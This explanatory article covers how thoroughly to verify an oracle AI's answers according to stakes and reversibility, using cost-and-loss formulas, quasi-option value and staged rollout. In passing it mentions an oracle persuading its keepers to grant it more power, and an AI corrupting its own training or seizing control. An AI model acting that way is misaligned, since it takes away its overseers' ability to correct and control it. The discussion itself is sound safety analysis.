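# How thoroughly to check an AI's answers, given the stakes and reversibility of acting on them

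## What does it mean to check an AI's answer before acting on it?

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. If a person asks it for a design or a forecast, the answer has an effect only when someone uses it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

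*A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012) discusses oracles that act as advisors, question-answerers and predictors, and argues that many of the proposals are either unsafe or as hard to build safely as an AI that fully shares human values. In conversation with Wiblin (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defended a recent version of the idea, "Scientist AI", which is built around an honest predictor. Critics doubt that it would be technically solid in practice, or ready in time to matter.

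People can test any oracle's answers before acting on them. Verification depth is the amount of independent work put into the test, from a quick reading to full replication. Deeper checks take longer, and an oracle may produce more designs in an afternoon than a laboratory can test in a year. One response is to test fully only the answers whose failure would do serious and permanent harm, and to check the rest lightly.

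### The answer, the action and the consequences

The answer is information, such as a drawing, a formula or a string of genetic code. The action is what people do with that information, and the consequences are everything that follows, including effects nobody asked for. Each can go wrong. A drawing of a machine part may contain an error, or the workshop may use a weaker steel than the drawing specifies. Even if the drawing and the workmanship are both sound, the part may fail because nobody told the AI that the machine shakes.

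Some answers are hard to separate from action because reading them can be enough to influence the reader. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, discusses at length an oracle that persuades its keepers to give it more power. Technical designs are much easier to separate from action, as an example from biology showed in August 2026. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Such models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the team generated and filtered thousands of candidate sequences and picked nearly 300. At that point the designs existed only as text.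 The team then synthesised 285 of them and assembled them in cells of the bacterium *E. coli*, and 16 produced phages that reproduced and killed bacteria.

To make a virus from an AI-designed sequence, someone has to turn the sequence into physical DNA, assemble it correctly and test it. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* treats each of those stages as a chance to reduce risk. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, want the law to require screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. Such screening checks the action, whether a person or a model wrote the sequence. The developers had also safeguarded the model's answers by leaving viruses that infect humans out of its training data. *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* (Kovac, 2026) quotes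 Inglesby and Hanke as saying that further training on pathogen data could partly undo this safeguard.

### Three examples

Three imagined answers will recur. All of them are designs, and all would fit in an ordinary computer file.

The first is a machine bracket, a steel arm that holds a motor to the frame of a factory machine. The oracle supplies a drawing and specifies the metal.

The second is a drug candidate. The oracle proposes a molecule, predicts that it will block a certain enzyme and describes how to make it.

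The third example is a self-replicating bacterium that digests an industrial solvent in polluted soil. OECD's *Designing bacteria for the environment* traces the idea of releasing engineered bacteria for such work to the beginning of recombinant DNA technology in the early 1970s. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, a reader imagined a similar case, asking an oracle for a useful synthetic microbe and getting back a genome and a document on how well it works. The reader worried about what else the microbe might do.

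### The ladder of verification depth

An expert can check an answer by reading it and judging whether it makes sense. This catches wrong units, missing steps and claims that contradict textbook facts, but it is poor at catching wrong numbers that look ordinary. Suppose the bracket is a flat arm 40 mm wide and 10 mm deep, and the motor pulls down on it with 2,000 newtons (the weight of about 200 kg) 100 mm from the frame. An expert reading the drawing would see nothing odd in these numbers.

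A **spot check** tests a few claims properly and leaves the rest unchecked. The checker might compare one bolt size with the manufacturer's table, or read two of the forty papers cited in support of the drug. The same method works on a whole stream of answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests exhaustively testing perhaps a thousand answers, chosen at random after the oracle has given them, on questions that people could have solved themselves with enough time. If all thousand pass, the error rate is very probably below 0.3 per cent. A million answers could still include up to 3,000 bad ones, and nobody would know which they were.

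**Automatic tests.** Software can simulate the bracket under load, compare the drug with known toxic compounds, or search the microbe's genome for known toxin genes. Once the tests exist, running them a thousand times takes little effort. But they check only for what somebody thought to include, and tests that compare a design with known examples become less reliable as designs become less familiar. *From prompts to genomes*, a paper on AI-driven sequence design, argues that the further a new genome sequence is from anything known, the less a checker can learn from similarity and the more they need functional tests and a safety assessment.

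**Independent recalculation** means working the result out again with one's own method and with tools that do not come from the oracle. For the bracket, the bending moment at the frame is 2,000 N × 0.1 m = 200 N·m. A rectangular arm of width *b* and depth *h* has a section modulus (its resistance to bending) of *bh*²/6, here about 667 mm³. Dividing the moment by the modulus gives a stress of 300 megapascals. Common structural steel starts to deform permanently at about 250, so the arm would bend. At a depth of 15 mm the stress falls to about 133 and the arm holds. Recalculating reveals a fault that the reading missed, but it still assumes a load of 2,000 newtons. If the motor vibrates, the real load may be far higher, and the calculated stress would then be too low even though the arithmetic is correct.

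**Laboratory replication** means making the thing and testing it. A technician hangs weights on the bracket until it fails, or a chemist synthesises the molecule and measures whether it blocks the enzyme. In the phage experiment, all 285 synthesised designs had passed the team's filtering, but only 16 of them, about 6 per cent, worked, which gives a rough measure of how much laboratory testing adds. That count covers only whether the phages worked, not whether they were safe. The 269 failures were harmless because a phage that does not grow does nothing, but a phage that grew, killed *E. coli* and also did something unwelcome would have been counted as a success.

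Using such phages as medicine would take much more checking. *Combating antimicrobial resistance through multimodal data via artificial intelligence*, a review, calls for laboratory tests of which clinically important strains each phage attacks. It also calls for searching each genome for toxin genes, antibiotic-resistance genes and the genes that let a virus lie dormant inside its host. The next questions are how the bacteria evolve in response and how the patient's immune system reacts.

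**Full replication plus a search for side effects** means that an independent team redoes everything the action relies on, then looks for effects the answer never mentioned. Every other check on the ladder tests only whether the answer's claims are true. For the bracket, the unmentioned effects are few and engineers know most of them, such as corrosion, fatigue or a sharp edge near a cable. For the microbe, they include whatever the solvent turns into as the microbe digests it. The OECD chapter lists toxic intermediates, predators and competing organisms among the factors that determine how a clean-up turns out, but a flask holding one strain and one pollutant contains no predators or competitors. A search for side effects also has no natural stopping point, so the team can report which effects it looked for and did not find, but not that there are none.

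The ladder is a rule of thumb whose order suits physical designs but not every kind of answer. For example, a computer can check a fully formalised mathematical proof line by line. That automatic test settles more than any amount of expert reading, and there is no laboratory work to do. The main remaining question is whether the formal statement is the one people meant.

For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish light checks from full checks. A light check is a brief test, such as an expert reading or an automatic test suite, that takes little effort and misses many faults. A full check tests everything the action relies on, using people and tools that do not depend on the AI that gave the answer. Independence matters as much as effort. If the AI misread the question and also wrote the test suite, both may contain the same misreading, and the wrong answer will pass. A check's detection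 probability is the chance that it finds a fault that is present. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after an answer has passed.

### Stakes, reversibility and triage

The stakes of an answer are the harm that would follow if it were wrong and people acted on it. They don't depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong, or on how long or difficult it is. If people ask an AI whether a dam will hold, the stakes are a flooded valley, even if the AI is right 999 times in 1,000 and its answer is only "yes, it will hold."

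Reversibility is how fully, quickly and easily people can undo the effects of an action once they notice a fault. A mechanic can unbolt a faulty bracket in ten minutes. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug, but that does not repair a liver it has already damaged. Nobody can remove a microbe that has spread through a river system.

Stakes and reversibility depend on how an answer is used. A microbe in a sealed steel tank is a modest risk because the operator can kill it with heat, but that safeguard is lost if somebody pours the culture on a field. A bracket design has low stakes in one test machine, but the stakes rise if it goes into 100,000 vehicles. To decide how thoroughly to check an answer, people therefore need to know what somebody plans to do with it and notice when that plan changes.

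Triage means deciding how deeply to check each answer based on the stakes and reversibility of its intended use. A tier is a class of answers that all get the same depth of checking. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sorts federal automation projects in a similar way, scoring each and placing it at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. The score reflects effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, as well as how long those effects last and whether officials can reverse them. An older wording of the guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, focused on reversibility, describing impacts at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and those at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual". Projects at the second level or above need peer review, according to the Government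 of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The scheme is only a partial model for an oracle because it rates a whole project, whose decisions resemble one another, whereas someone can ask an oracle about subjects as different as brackets and microbes on the same day.

Triage exists because checking capacity is limited. Checking capacity means the expert hours, laboratory time and calendar time available for checks in a given period. Calendar time is included because spending more money does not always make a check faster. If a side effect takes two years to appear, hiring more staff will not make it appear sooner.

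### Where the idea comes from

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave an early version of this reasoning in 2012. They advised people to prefer questions whose answers others can check independently and whose solutions people can reverse. They contrasted designing a bulldozer with reorganising the world economy. Engineers can check the plans for a bulldozer, build one, test it in an empty yard and scrap it if it malfunctions. Nobody can test an economic plan on a separate world economy first. Its results would take years to appear and would be hard to separate from the effects of other events. By then, firms and households would have adapted to the new system. The companion paper describes a related risk, that society might come to depend on the oracle so heavily that nobody dares to turn it off.

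The bulldozer does well on both ease of checking and reversibility, and the economy does badly on both, but some cases do well on only one. The calculations for demolishing an old dam may be easy to check, but the demolition is final. A shop may be unable to test a pricing formula in advance, but it can go back to the old prices next week if sales drop. Judging by size would be misleading for the microbe, because its plans are as compact as the bulldozer's, but it behaves much more like the economy once it is in open soil.

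Their advice is about which questions to ask, whereas triage applies to the answers people already have. If most answers are like the bulldozer, a light check will do for them, and experts can spend their time on the few that are like the microbe. Suppose that only one answer in a hundred needs a full check. An oracle that gives 10,000 usable answers a year would then require 100 full checks a year. Checking capacity may still be a serious limit, depending on how long each full check takes, how much harm slips through the light checks on the other 9,900, and whether anyone can pick out the right hundred without examining all 10,000 first.

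## How much checking is an answer worth?

A check is worth doing when the expected harm it prevents outweighs the effort it takes. People can measure the effort of checking and the expected harm from failure in the same unit, add them for each depth of check, and pick the depth with the lowest total.

### The cost-and-loss rule

Call the chance that an answer contains a fault *p*, and the loss if people act on the faulty answer *L*. With no check, the expected loss is *pL*. A check *i* costs *cᵢ* and has a detection probability of *dᵢ*, so it misses a fault with probability 1 − *dᵢ*. The residual risk after that check is *p*(1 − *dᵢ*)*L*, and the total cost of choosing it is

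*cᵢ* + *p*(1 − *dᵢ*)*L*.

The rule is to choose the check with the smallest total. Not checking counts as an option with zero cost and zero probability of detecting a fault. The rule assumes that a fault does no further harm once somebody finds it, because people can correct the answer or throw it away.

Suppose that 2 per cent of answers are faulty, and that we measure both checking and damage in expert hours, valued at $100 each. A light check takes 1 hour and catches 30 per cent of faults. Replication takes 40 hours and catches 80 per cent. A full check takes 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, and catches 98 per cent. A failed bracket does damage worth 500 hours ($50,000), a faulty drug 100,000 hours ($10 million) and a harmful microbe 100 million hours ($10 billion).

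| Total cost in expert hours | Bracket | Drug | Microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Light check | **8** | 1,401 | 1,400,001 |
| Replication | 42 | **440** | 400,040 |
| Full check | 2,000.2 | 2,040 | **42,000** |

These figures are made up. Every column uses the same fault rate and the same checks so that only the loss changes. A real full check of a bracket would take days, not a year.

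For the bracket, the light check has the lowest total at 8 hours, with 1 hour of reading and 7 of residual risk. Replication would cut the residual risk by 5 hours, to 2, but would take 39 more hours of work. For the drug, replication has the lowest total at 440 hours. A full check totals 2,040 hours, slightly more than not checking at all. For the microbe, the full check has by far the lowest total at 42,000 hours, of which only 2,000 are work and 40,000 are residual risk.

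Moving from check *i* to a deeper check *j* is worthwhile if the extra time it takes, *cⱼ* − *cᵢ*, is less than the extra harm it can be expected to prevent, *p*(*dⱼ* − *dᵢ*)*L*. With these figures, a light check becomes worthwhile when the loss exceeds about 167 hours, replication at 3,900 hours, and a full check at about 544,000 hours.

In *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, Anand and Singh (2026) derive almost the same condition for chains of AI programs that pass work to one another. They add a factor of 1 − *g*, where *g* is the chance that whoever uses the checked work introduces a fresh error. This factor applies to an oracle's answers too. If the workshop ruins one bracket in ten by using the wrong steel, checking the drawing is worth a tenth less, because those brackets will fail anyway. Anand and Singh tested their formulas only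 on simulated data with costs they set by hand, so the tests confirm the algebra but don't show how large any real benefit would be.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If a checker spends an hour on each of 1,000 bracket drawings, 20 of them faulty, this light check will catch 6 faults. If the checker also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the sound drawings, 49 good ones go back. When each takes 50 hours to redo, the false alarms add about 2.5 hours per answer, and it takes less time overall not to check brackets at all. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) accounts for false alarms with a formula that penalises accepting wrong answers, rejecting right ones and each use of a stronger check. *BudgetVerify* (2026) reports a related problem in a system that gives answers to financial questions a low, middle or high level of checking. In some tests, this mixture did as well as or better than applying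 the strongest check to every answer, possibly because the strongest checker sometimes changed answers that were already right.

### The option of not acting

Even the best available check leaves 40,000 hours of residual risk, so the developer of the microbe also has to ask whether to release it at all. Not acting on an answer needs no checking and carries no risk from the answer, but people lose any benefit it would have brought. If using the microbe would save 30,000 hours compared with digging out the polluted soil, digging is the better choice. The developer should decide this before running the full check, because the risk would outweigh the savings even if the microbe passed.

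*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The paper studies the facts that AI agents (programs that act by themselves) store between sessions. For example, an agent might have a delivery address that a customer gave it sixty days ago. It can reasonably send some printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and should not send the item if it cannot.

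As the loss from acting on a faulty answer grows in this model, with the fault probability, the benefit and the available check held fixed, the best choice changes from acting without checking, to checking before acting, to neither checking nor acting. If the check costs enough, the middle stage disappears. The last stage occurs because the check can miss faults, so beyond some loss even an answer that passes is too risky to act on. A perfect check would remain worthwhile however large the loss became, as long as it cost less than the expected benefit of acting only on an answer that passes.

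If the microbe's benefit is 50,000 hours, a full check followed by release is the best choice as long as the estimated loss is below 120 million. At 100 million, the microbe is only just worth releasing, and raising the estimate by a quarter would reverse the decision.

The value of a check also depends on whether people will act on the result. If a company has promised to release the microbe whatever the tests find, the tests cannot prevent any harm. Wang and colleagues credit this point to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. People can also wait, which has added value when an action is irreversible because it keeps the choice open.

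### When nobody knows the fault rate

A new kind of answer has no track record from which to estimate *p*, but even a poor guess can lead to the right choice of check. For the drug, replication is cheapest at any fault rate between about 0.08 and 11 per cent. For the microbe, the full check is cheapest at any rate above about 0.01 per cent.

The decision to act is much more sensitive to *p*, because residual risk grows in proportion to it. If 20 per cent of microbe designs are faulty instead of 2, the residual risk after a full check is 400,000 hours, and a benefit of 50,000 hours is far too small to justify release. If the rate is 0.2 per cent, the residual risk is 4,000 hours and release looks easy to justify. People can therefore be fairly confident that the microbe needs a full check and still have little idea whether to release it afterwards.

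*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends fully reviewing a random fraction of cases, partly because an AI tends to repeat its errors from one case to the next. These audits would work well for brackets, since an oracle might supply thousands of similar designs, enough for the thousand-answer test described earlier. But we would learn little about the first microbe from auditing a thousand brackets.

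The detection probability can also change. Anand and Singh's model includes a low-cost check that sometimes gets worse, and its users have only an unreliable signal to warn them. Under certain conditions, their best policy is to use this check while it is probably working, then switch to whichever other option has the lowest expected cost, which may be no check at all. In the drug example, suppose that contaminated chemicals reduce the detection probability of replication from 0.8 to 0.2. Its total rises from 440 to 1,640 hours, so the one-hour light check, with a total of 1,401 hours, would be a better choice.

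### Losses without a price

The loss from a broken bracket is mostly the cost of repair, but there is no agreed price for a river system that never recovers. People who price it differently may reach opposite decisions from the same test results. Wang and colleagues warn that a badly chosen loss can shift the line between acting and declining without anyone noticing, and they recommend documenting and auditing losses set by hand.

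*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) shows how much the weighting of errors can matter when an AI answers questions about medical images. The researchers calculated how much of the workload the AI could handle while its error rate stayed under a cap. They first counted all errors equally, then gave errors on the most consequential questions nine times the weight of errors on the least consequential. On one dataset, with a 20 per cent cap, this change roughly halved the share of the workload the AI could handle. On another, the share rose slightly.

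People can cap the probability of the worst losses instead of putting a value on them. For example, they might rule that no answer may carry more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanent disaster, whatever its benefits. The microbe would then fail even after a full check, because a 2 per cent fault rate and a 2 per cent miss rate leave a 1 in 2,500 chance of disaster. To meet the cap, the check would need to catch 99.5 per cent of faults. Wang and colleagues combine a cap with two other conditions. Their agent may act only if the probability of a loss above a set limit is small enough, the expected loss is below that limit, and the expected loss is no greater than the loss from not acting.

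A cap on the chance of disaster still implies a judgement of how bad the disaster would be, even if nobody states it. Anyone who refuses a benefit of 50,000 hours because of a 1 in 2,500 chance of disaster is treating the disaster as worse than losing 125 million hours. The cap also depends on *p* as much as the cost-and-loss rule does, so it doesn't help when the fault rate is unknown. Nor does a cap on each answer limit the total risk. If people act on 1,000 answers that each carry an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 per cent.

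Delay can cause deaths too. Suppose the drug would save ten lives a month, and a fault would kill 1,000 patients before doctors noticed. After replication, the chance that a fault remains is 0.4 per cent, or four expected deaths. A full check would reduce expected deaths from a fault to 0.4, but if it took a year, 120 people would die waiting. A cap strict enough to require the full check would cause far more deaths than it prevented.

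Deaths from delay are as permanent as deaths from a faulty drug, so irreversibility does not always favour waiting. The cost-and-loss rule can account for this if *c* includes the harm from delay as well as the experts' time. The case for a cap is stronger for the microbe, because polluted soil can often wait another year and nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the damage. Checking one answer may also delay others. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this delay for a reviewer with a queue of drafts, and finds that when the queue is longer, it makes sense to check only the drafts that look riskiest.

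### Experiments on spending a checking budget

When expert hours are scarce, it helps to compare how much expected loss each hour of checking prevents. A light check prevents 600 hours of loss per hour of work for a drug and 3 for a bracket, while going from replication to a full check of the microbe prevents about 184. Experts with several drugs waiting should therefore give each drug a light check before they finish the full check of the microbe, as long as nobody releases the microbe in the meantime.

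*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes a similar score for scientific claims. The score multiplies several factors, including uncertainty, the consequences of an error and the likely gain from a deeper check, then divides the product by the expected cost. Pilot projects would still have to estimate these terms and test the resulting rankings.

Most experiments so far have targeted the chance or size of an error rather than the harm from acting on it. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) studied surveys in which an AI predicts people's answers and a limited number of real answers correct the predictions. Questions need more real answers when more variance remains after the AI's prediction. If researchers knew this variance in advance, the best division would follow a square-root rule, so a question with four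 times the variance of another would get twice as many answers, given equal importance and cost. Since they don't know it, the method estimates the variance as answers arrive and requests the next answer for the question where it should reduce error most.

In simulations with 100 questions, the method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7 per cent fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions, the reduction was at most 4.5 per cent, and an even split was more accurate when the total was below about 1,650 answers. The method did worse there because it relied on small samples to estimate variance. If the first few people happened to agree on a yes-or-no question, the estimated variance fell, and the method assigned that question too few further answers. Someone who stops checking an oracle carefully after a few good answers could make the same mistake.

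Ye and colleagues' formula can give some questions more weight, for instance because more money depends on them. With unequal weights on the real survey, the method's error was up to 15.4 per cent lower than an even split's. But the weights were constructed, and the experiment measured the accuracy of survey estimates, not the results of decisions based on them.

Another approach is to check the answers the AI seems least certain about. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) tested this on programming and mathematics problems, measuring uncertainty from the probabilities a language model assigned to the words in its own answers. This measure was useful for some problems and close to useless for others. Among the quarter of programming problems expected to take the most resources to check, one model got 71 per cent wrong, but its uncertainty barely distinguished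 the wrong answers from the right ones. A more elaborate method that learned as it went did not reliably beat a simple cut-off.

Yang then sorted the problems into four groups by expected cost and gave each group its own cut-off. With a tenth of the budget needed to check everything, this raised the share of checks that found an error from 71 to 88 per cent for one model on programming problems, but lowered it from 52 to 32 per cent for another model on mathematics. Yang proposes testing the grouping on a sample before relying on it. An oracle's uncertainty might likewise be a good guide to faulty brackets and a poor guide to faulty microbes. Even where uncertainty was a good guide, it would only identify answers likely to be wrong, and Yang's measure of success weighted every error equally.

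In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) also took severity into account. They ranked 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, by the estimated chance of error multiplied by ease of repair and by severity. They calculated that a reviewer checking the top fifth would see about 102 repairable errors, compared with about 43 if the answers were ranked by the chance of error alone. But the share of severity-weighted error left unreviewed would rise from about 55 to 67 per cent.

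This happened because the worst errors were hard to repair. A wrong number scored 1 for severity and 1 for ease of repair, for a product of 1. A wrong conclusion scored 3 for severity but only 0.2 for ease of repair, for a product of 0.6, so at the same estimated chance of error the wrong number ranked higher. That order is poor for dangerous answers, because a reviewer who finds a serious flaw in the microbe's genome can keep the microbe in the laboratory without knowing how to fix the flaw. The result also depends on the narrow range of severity scores that Park and colleagues chose. The losses in the worked example differ by a factor of 200,000, and with a range that wide, severity would easily outweigh ease of repair.

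Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test of whether checks should follow the stakes. They kept the action and evidence the same and changed only the loss, with 500 simulated cases at each of three levels. Their method checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8 per cent of the medium-loss cases and 62.8 per cent of the high-loss cases. In the high-loss cases, its rate of harmful actions was zero, compared with 64.2 per cent when it ignored the size of the loss.

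Wang and colleagues' main experiment, on simulated everyday tasks, suggests that declining to act contributes importantly to such results. Their method again allowed no harmful actions, but it allowed an action in only 44 per cent of cases. Checking everything used more checks and allowed more actions, and 24 per cent of all cases under that policy ended in harm. When the researchers applied the core of their method to a different set of simulated tasks, it allowed harmful actions in about 8 per cent of cases. The simulators counted only the harms that their designers had programmed in, which did not include delayed effects.

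## What makes acting on an answer reversible?

The cost-and-loss rule treats the loss *L* as one number, but much of it depends on what happens after a fault takes effect. Suppose the oracle's bracket bends slightly instead of breaking, so that the motor runs out of line and the machine spoils parts worth 40 expert hours a day. If the operators notice after ten days and spend 100 hours putting things right, the loss is 40 × 10 + 100 = 500 hours, the figure assumed for the bracket earlier. For an error that people can recover from, the loss is roughly

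harm per day × days until someone notices + cost of repair.

If nobody notices the error for 100 days, the loss is 4,100 hours. Replication is worthwhile once the loss reaches 3,900 hours, so the bracket now warrants that deeper check, even though the drawing is no more likely to be wrong than before.

### How a recoverable error becomes permanent

How long a harm goes unnoticed depends on how soon it becomes visible and whether anyone is looking for it. People usually notice within minutes when a machine stops. A drug that slowly damages the liver may be on sale for years before enough patients fall ill to raise suspicion, and doctors then have to trace the illness to the drug rather than to alcohol or a virus.

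The formula also assumes the same harm every day, which is wrong for anything that spreads or copies itself. Suppose the solvent-eating microbe escapes onto 10 square metres of soil and doubles its area every month, and a crew can sterilise 10,000 square metres a month. After nine months the microbe covers 5,120 square metres. If the crew starts then, the patch grows to 10,240 over the next month while the crew clears 10,000, and the crew clears the rest the month after. If the crew starts after ten months, the patch grows from 10,240 to 20,480 while the crew clears 10,000. That leaves 10,480, more than when the crew started, and the patch will keep growing every month.

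One month's delay has turned a two-month job into a permanent loss. People can reverse the error only while they can remove the microbe faster than it grows. Adding enough crews to increase capacity tenfold would postpone the deadline by only a little over three months.

An action is easier to reverse when its effects are contained, because people can only repair what they can reach. A manufacturer that knows where it sent every bracket can write to the owners, but nobody can recall a computer file once strangers have copied it. Even withdrawing a bad software update within hours may be too late, as CrowdStrike found in 2024 when one of its updates crashed millions of computers.

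Repairing damage has its own drawbacks and can cause new harm. For example, sterilising a field to kill a microbe also kills everything else living in the soil.

An action can also become irreversible because people come to depend on its result. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning. Similarly, if a solvent factory closed its incinerator after the microbe had worked well for five years, a fault discovered in the sixth would leave the factory with no other way to treat its waste. Dependence grows with time, so a slow fault is more likely to emerge after the old method is gone.

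### Low-stakes decisions

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about an AI's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it, so they can always correct its mistakes before these do much damage.

His formal definition has an AI that receives a series of *T* inputs and gives an output for each. Let *Uₜ*(*y*) be the expected value of the future if the AI gives output *y* at step *t* and then behaves as people would want at every later step. Let *ρ* be the largest difference that a choice of output at any one step can make to this value. Let *k* be the number of steps before the developers can train the AI on what happened. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an AI that behaves as people want throughout, to the order of

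*ρk*√*T*.

The product *ρk* is the damage the AI can do before a correction takes effect. Because of the square root, the shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If *ρ* is 1 hour and *k* is 10, the bound after 10,000 decisions is about 1,000 hours, or 0.1 hours per decision (leaving out a constant factor). After a million decisions, it is about 10,000 hours, or 0.01 hours per decision. For microbes like the one in the worked example, *ρ* is 100 million hours. Even if *k* were 1, the bound after 10,000 decisions would be 10 billion hours, which is too large to be reassuring.

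Developers in a low-stakes setting don't have to anticipate every unusual question, because they can train the AI on the questions that arrive. When the questions change, the AI may do badly until retraining improves it, but the mistakes in the meantime are tolerable. Christiano argues that because each *Uₜ* is defined assuming good behaviour afterwards, the total shortfall over *T* steps is the sum of the shortfalls at each step. Known results about learning from a stream of examples limit such a sum to the order of √*T*. Those results require convexity, a mathematical property that neural network training lacks, so he argued only that a similar guarantee is plausible.

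The guarantee also depends on the training signal, because retraining corrects only the mistakes that the signal penalizes. Christiano regarded finding a good enough signal as the main problem left once the stakes are low. He also had to assume that the AI can't corrupt its own training or seize control before the developers respond.

He was writing about training an AI, but the same reasoning applies to checking an oracle's answers. If a batch of brackets bends, people can check the next batch more strictly. Light checks suit answers when the worst loss from any one of them is small and people learn of faults quickly. A small loss per answer isn't enough if a fault takes ten years to discover, because people may have acted on thousands of similar answers by then.

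Small errors can still add up to a large one. Christiano imagined a society with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps. He wrote that if people can't understand what the AI is doing, the situation can deteriorate one small piece at a time.

A fixed limit makes this worse. Suppose 500 factories each ask an oracle whether they may discharge a little treated solvent into the same river, and the fish can survive 300 such discharges but not 301. Acting on the first 300 "yes" answers does no harm. Acting on the 301st kills the fish, so that answer isn't low-stakes by Christiano's definition, even though it reads exactly like the others. A reviewer would need a running total for the river to see the difference.

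Answers that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. One might describe how to make the microbe tolerate frost, and another how to make it digest a wider range of chemicals. Each change is reasonable for an experiment in a sealed tank, but a microbe with both might survive almost anywhere. A thousand answers form 499,500 pairs, so nobody can check every combination in advance. Reviewers can require anyone who combines two lightly checked answers to submit the result as a new answer with its own tier.

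### The value of keeping a choice open

An irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage, even when people expect it to turn out well, because they lose the chance to use what they learn later. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument about natural resource decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value.

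Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) gives a two-period example. A project costs 1, can't be undone, and has an even chance of paying 4 or nothing. People will find out which before the second period. Starting now is worth 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 on average. If people wait, they will start only after good news, so half the time they will gain 3. Because that gain comes later, they multiply it by a discount factor *β*, the present worth of one unit received next period. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5*β*, which is better than starting now if *β* is above two-thirds.

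If *β* is 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35, so starting now gives up 0.35 even though its expected profit is positive. Waiting without learning anything would be worth only 0.9, and in that case starting now would be better. The difference between 1.35 and 0.9 is the quasi-option value, 0.45.

If people in the example could get the cost of 1 back in the second period after bad news, starting now would be worth 1.45 and would beat waiting. A partial refund would also be enough if it covered more than about 78 per cent of the cost. People therefore don't need an action to be perfectly reversible before going ahead, but they need a fair idea of how much they could recover.

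OECD's *Quasi-option value* also treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. People who clear an ancient forest can sometimes grow another that looks much the same, though its ecology will differ. The chapter points out that delay has no quasi-option value if nothing can resolve the uncertainty. Experimenting on the microbe in sealed tanks of soil for a year might reduce the uncertainty, but keeping it in a freezer for that time would not.

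There are few estimates of how large this value is in practice, and they are inconsistent. Among the studies that OECD reviews, one on forests in Costa Rica found that it mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. A survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake found that the cost of committing early was more than 75 per cent of the average amount they would pay for the improvements.

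### Acting in stages

Sometimes people can learn about a harm only by acting. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) cites two 1984 papers on this situation, by Miller and Lad and by Freeman. If the effects of developing a natural resource can be learned only by developing it, then developing at least a small part now is better than waiting. In Attanasi and Montesano's example of oil drilling, deeper drilling destroys more of the site but is more likely to show whether there is any oil. This is the theoretical case for staged action, which means acting first on a small, contained scale and expanding only after observing the results.

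*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models the choice for a technology that society adopts over two periods. Wider adoption in the first period makes people more likely to discover a harm. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that there is a 1 in 4 chance of a harm of 4 per period, and that the discount factor is again 0.9. The expected harm equals the benefit, so irreversible full adoption has an expected value of zero. Waiting also has a value of zero, because nobody learns about the harm without adopting the technology.

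Adopting at half scale is better than either. If the harm is real, there is an even chance that it shows in the first period, and people then stay at half scale because they can't undo what they have adopted. If no harm shows, they expand. This plan is worth about 0.17. If people could reverse the adoption completely, they should go straight to full scale, because any harm would show at once and they could stop. That would be worth about 0.68, four times as much, with the same technology and the same risk.

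Acemoglu and Lensman advise more caution because they assume that evidence of harm emerges over time, no matter how few people use the technology. Both assumptions are partly right for the microbe. Researchers can find out in a laboratory whether it produces a toxin, but they may have to put it in real soil to learn how it competes with thousands of other species. Both models are about whole economies adopting AI, and neither explains why some adoption is irreversible, so they help more with the reasoning behind a first step than with deciding how large it should be.

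Drug developers test every new drug in stages. Trials usually begin with a few dozen volunteers, then expand to a few hundred patients and then to several hundred or a few thousand, and monitoring continues after approval. Suppose the oracle's drug candidate seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000. A trial of 30 people has a 3 per cent chance of including anyone the drug would harm. The chance rises to 26 per cent with 300 people and 95 per cent with 3,000. The largest trial would harm about three people on average, compared with about 1,000 if a million people took the drug without a trial.

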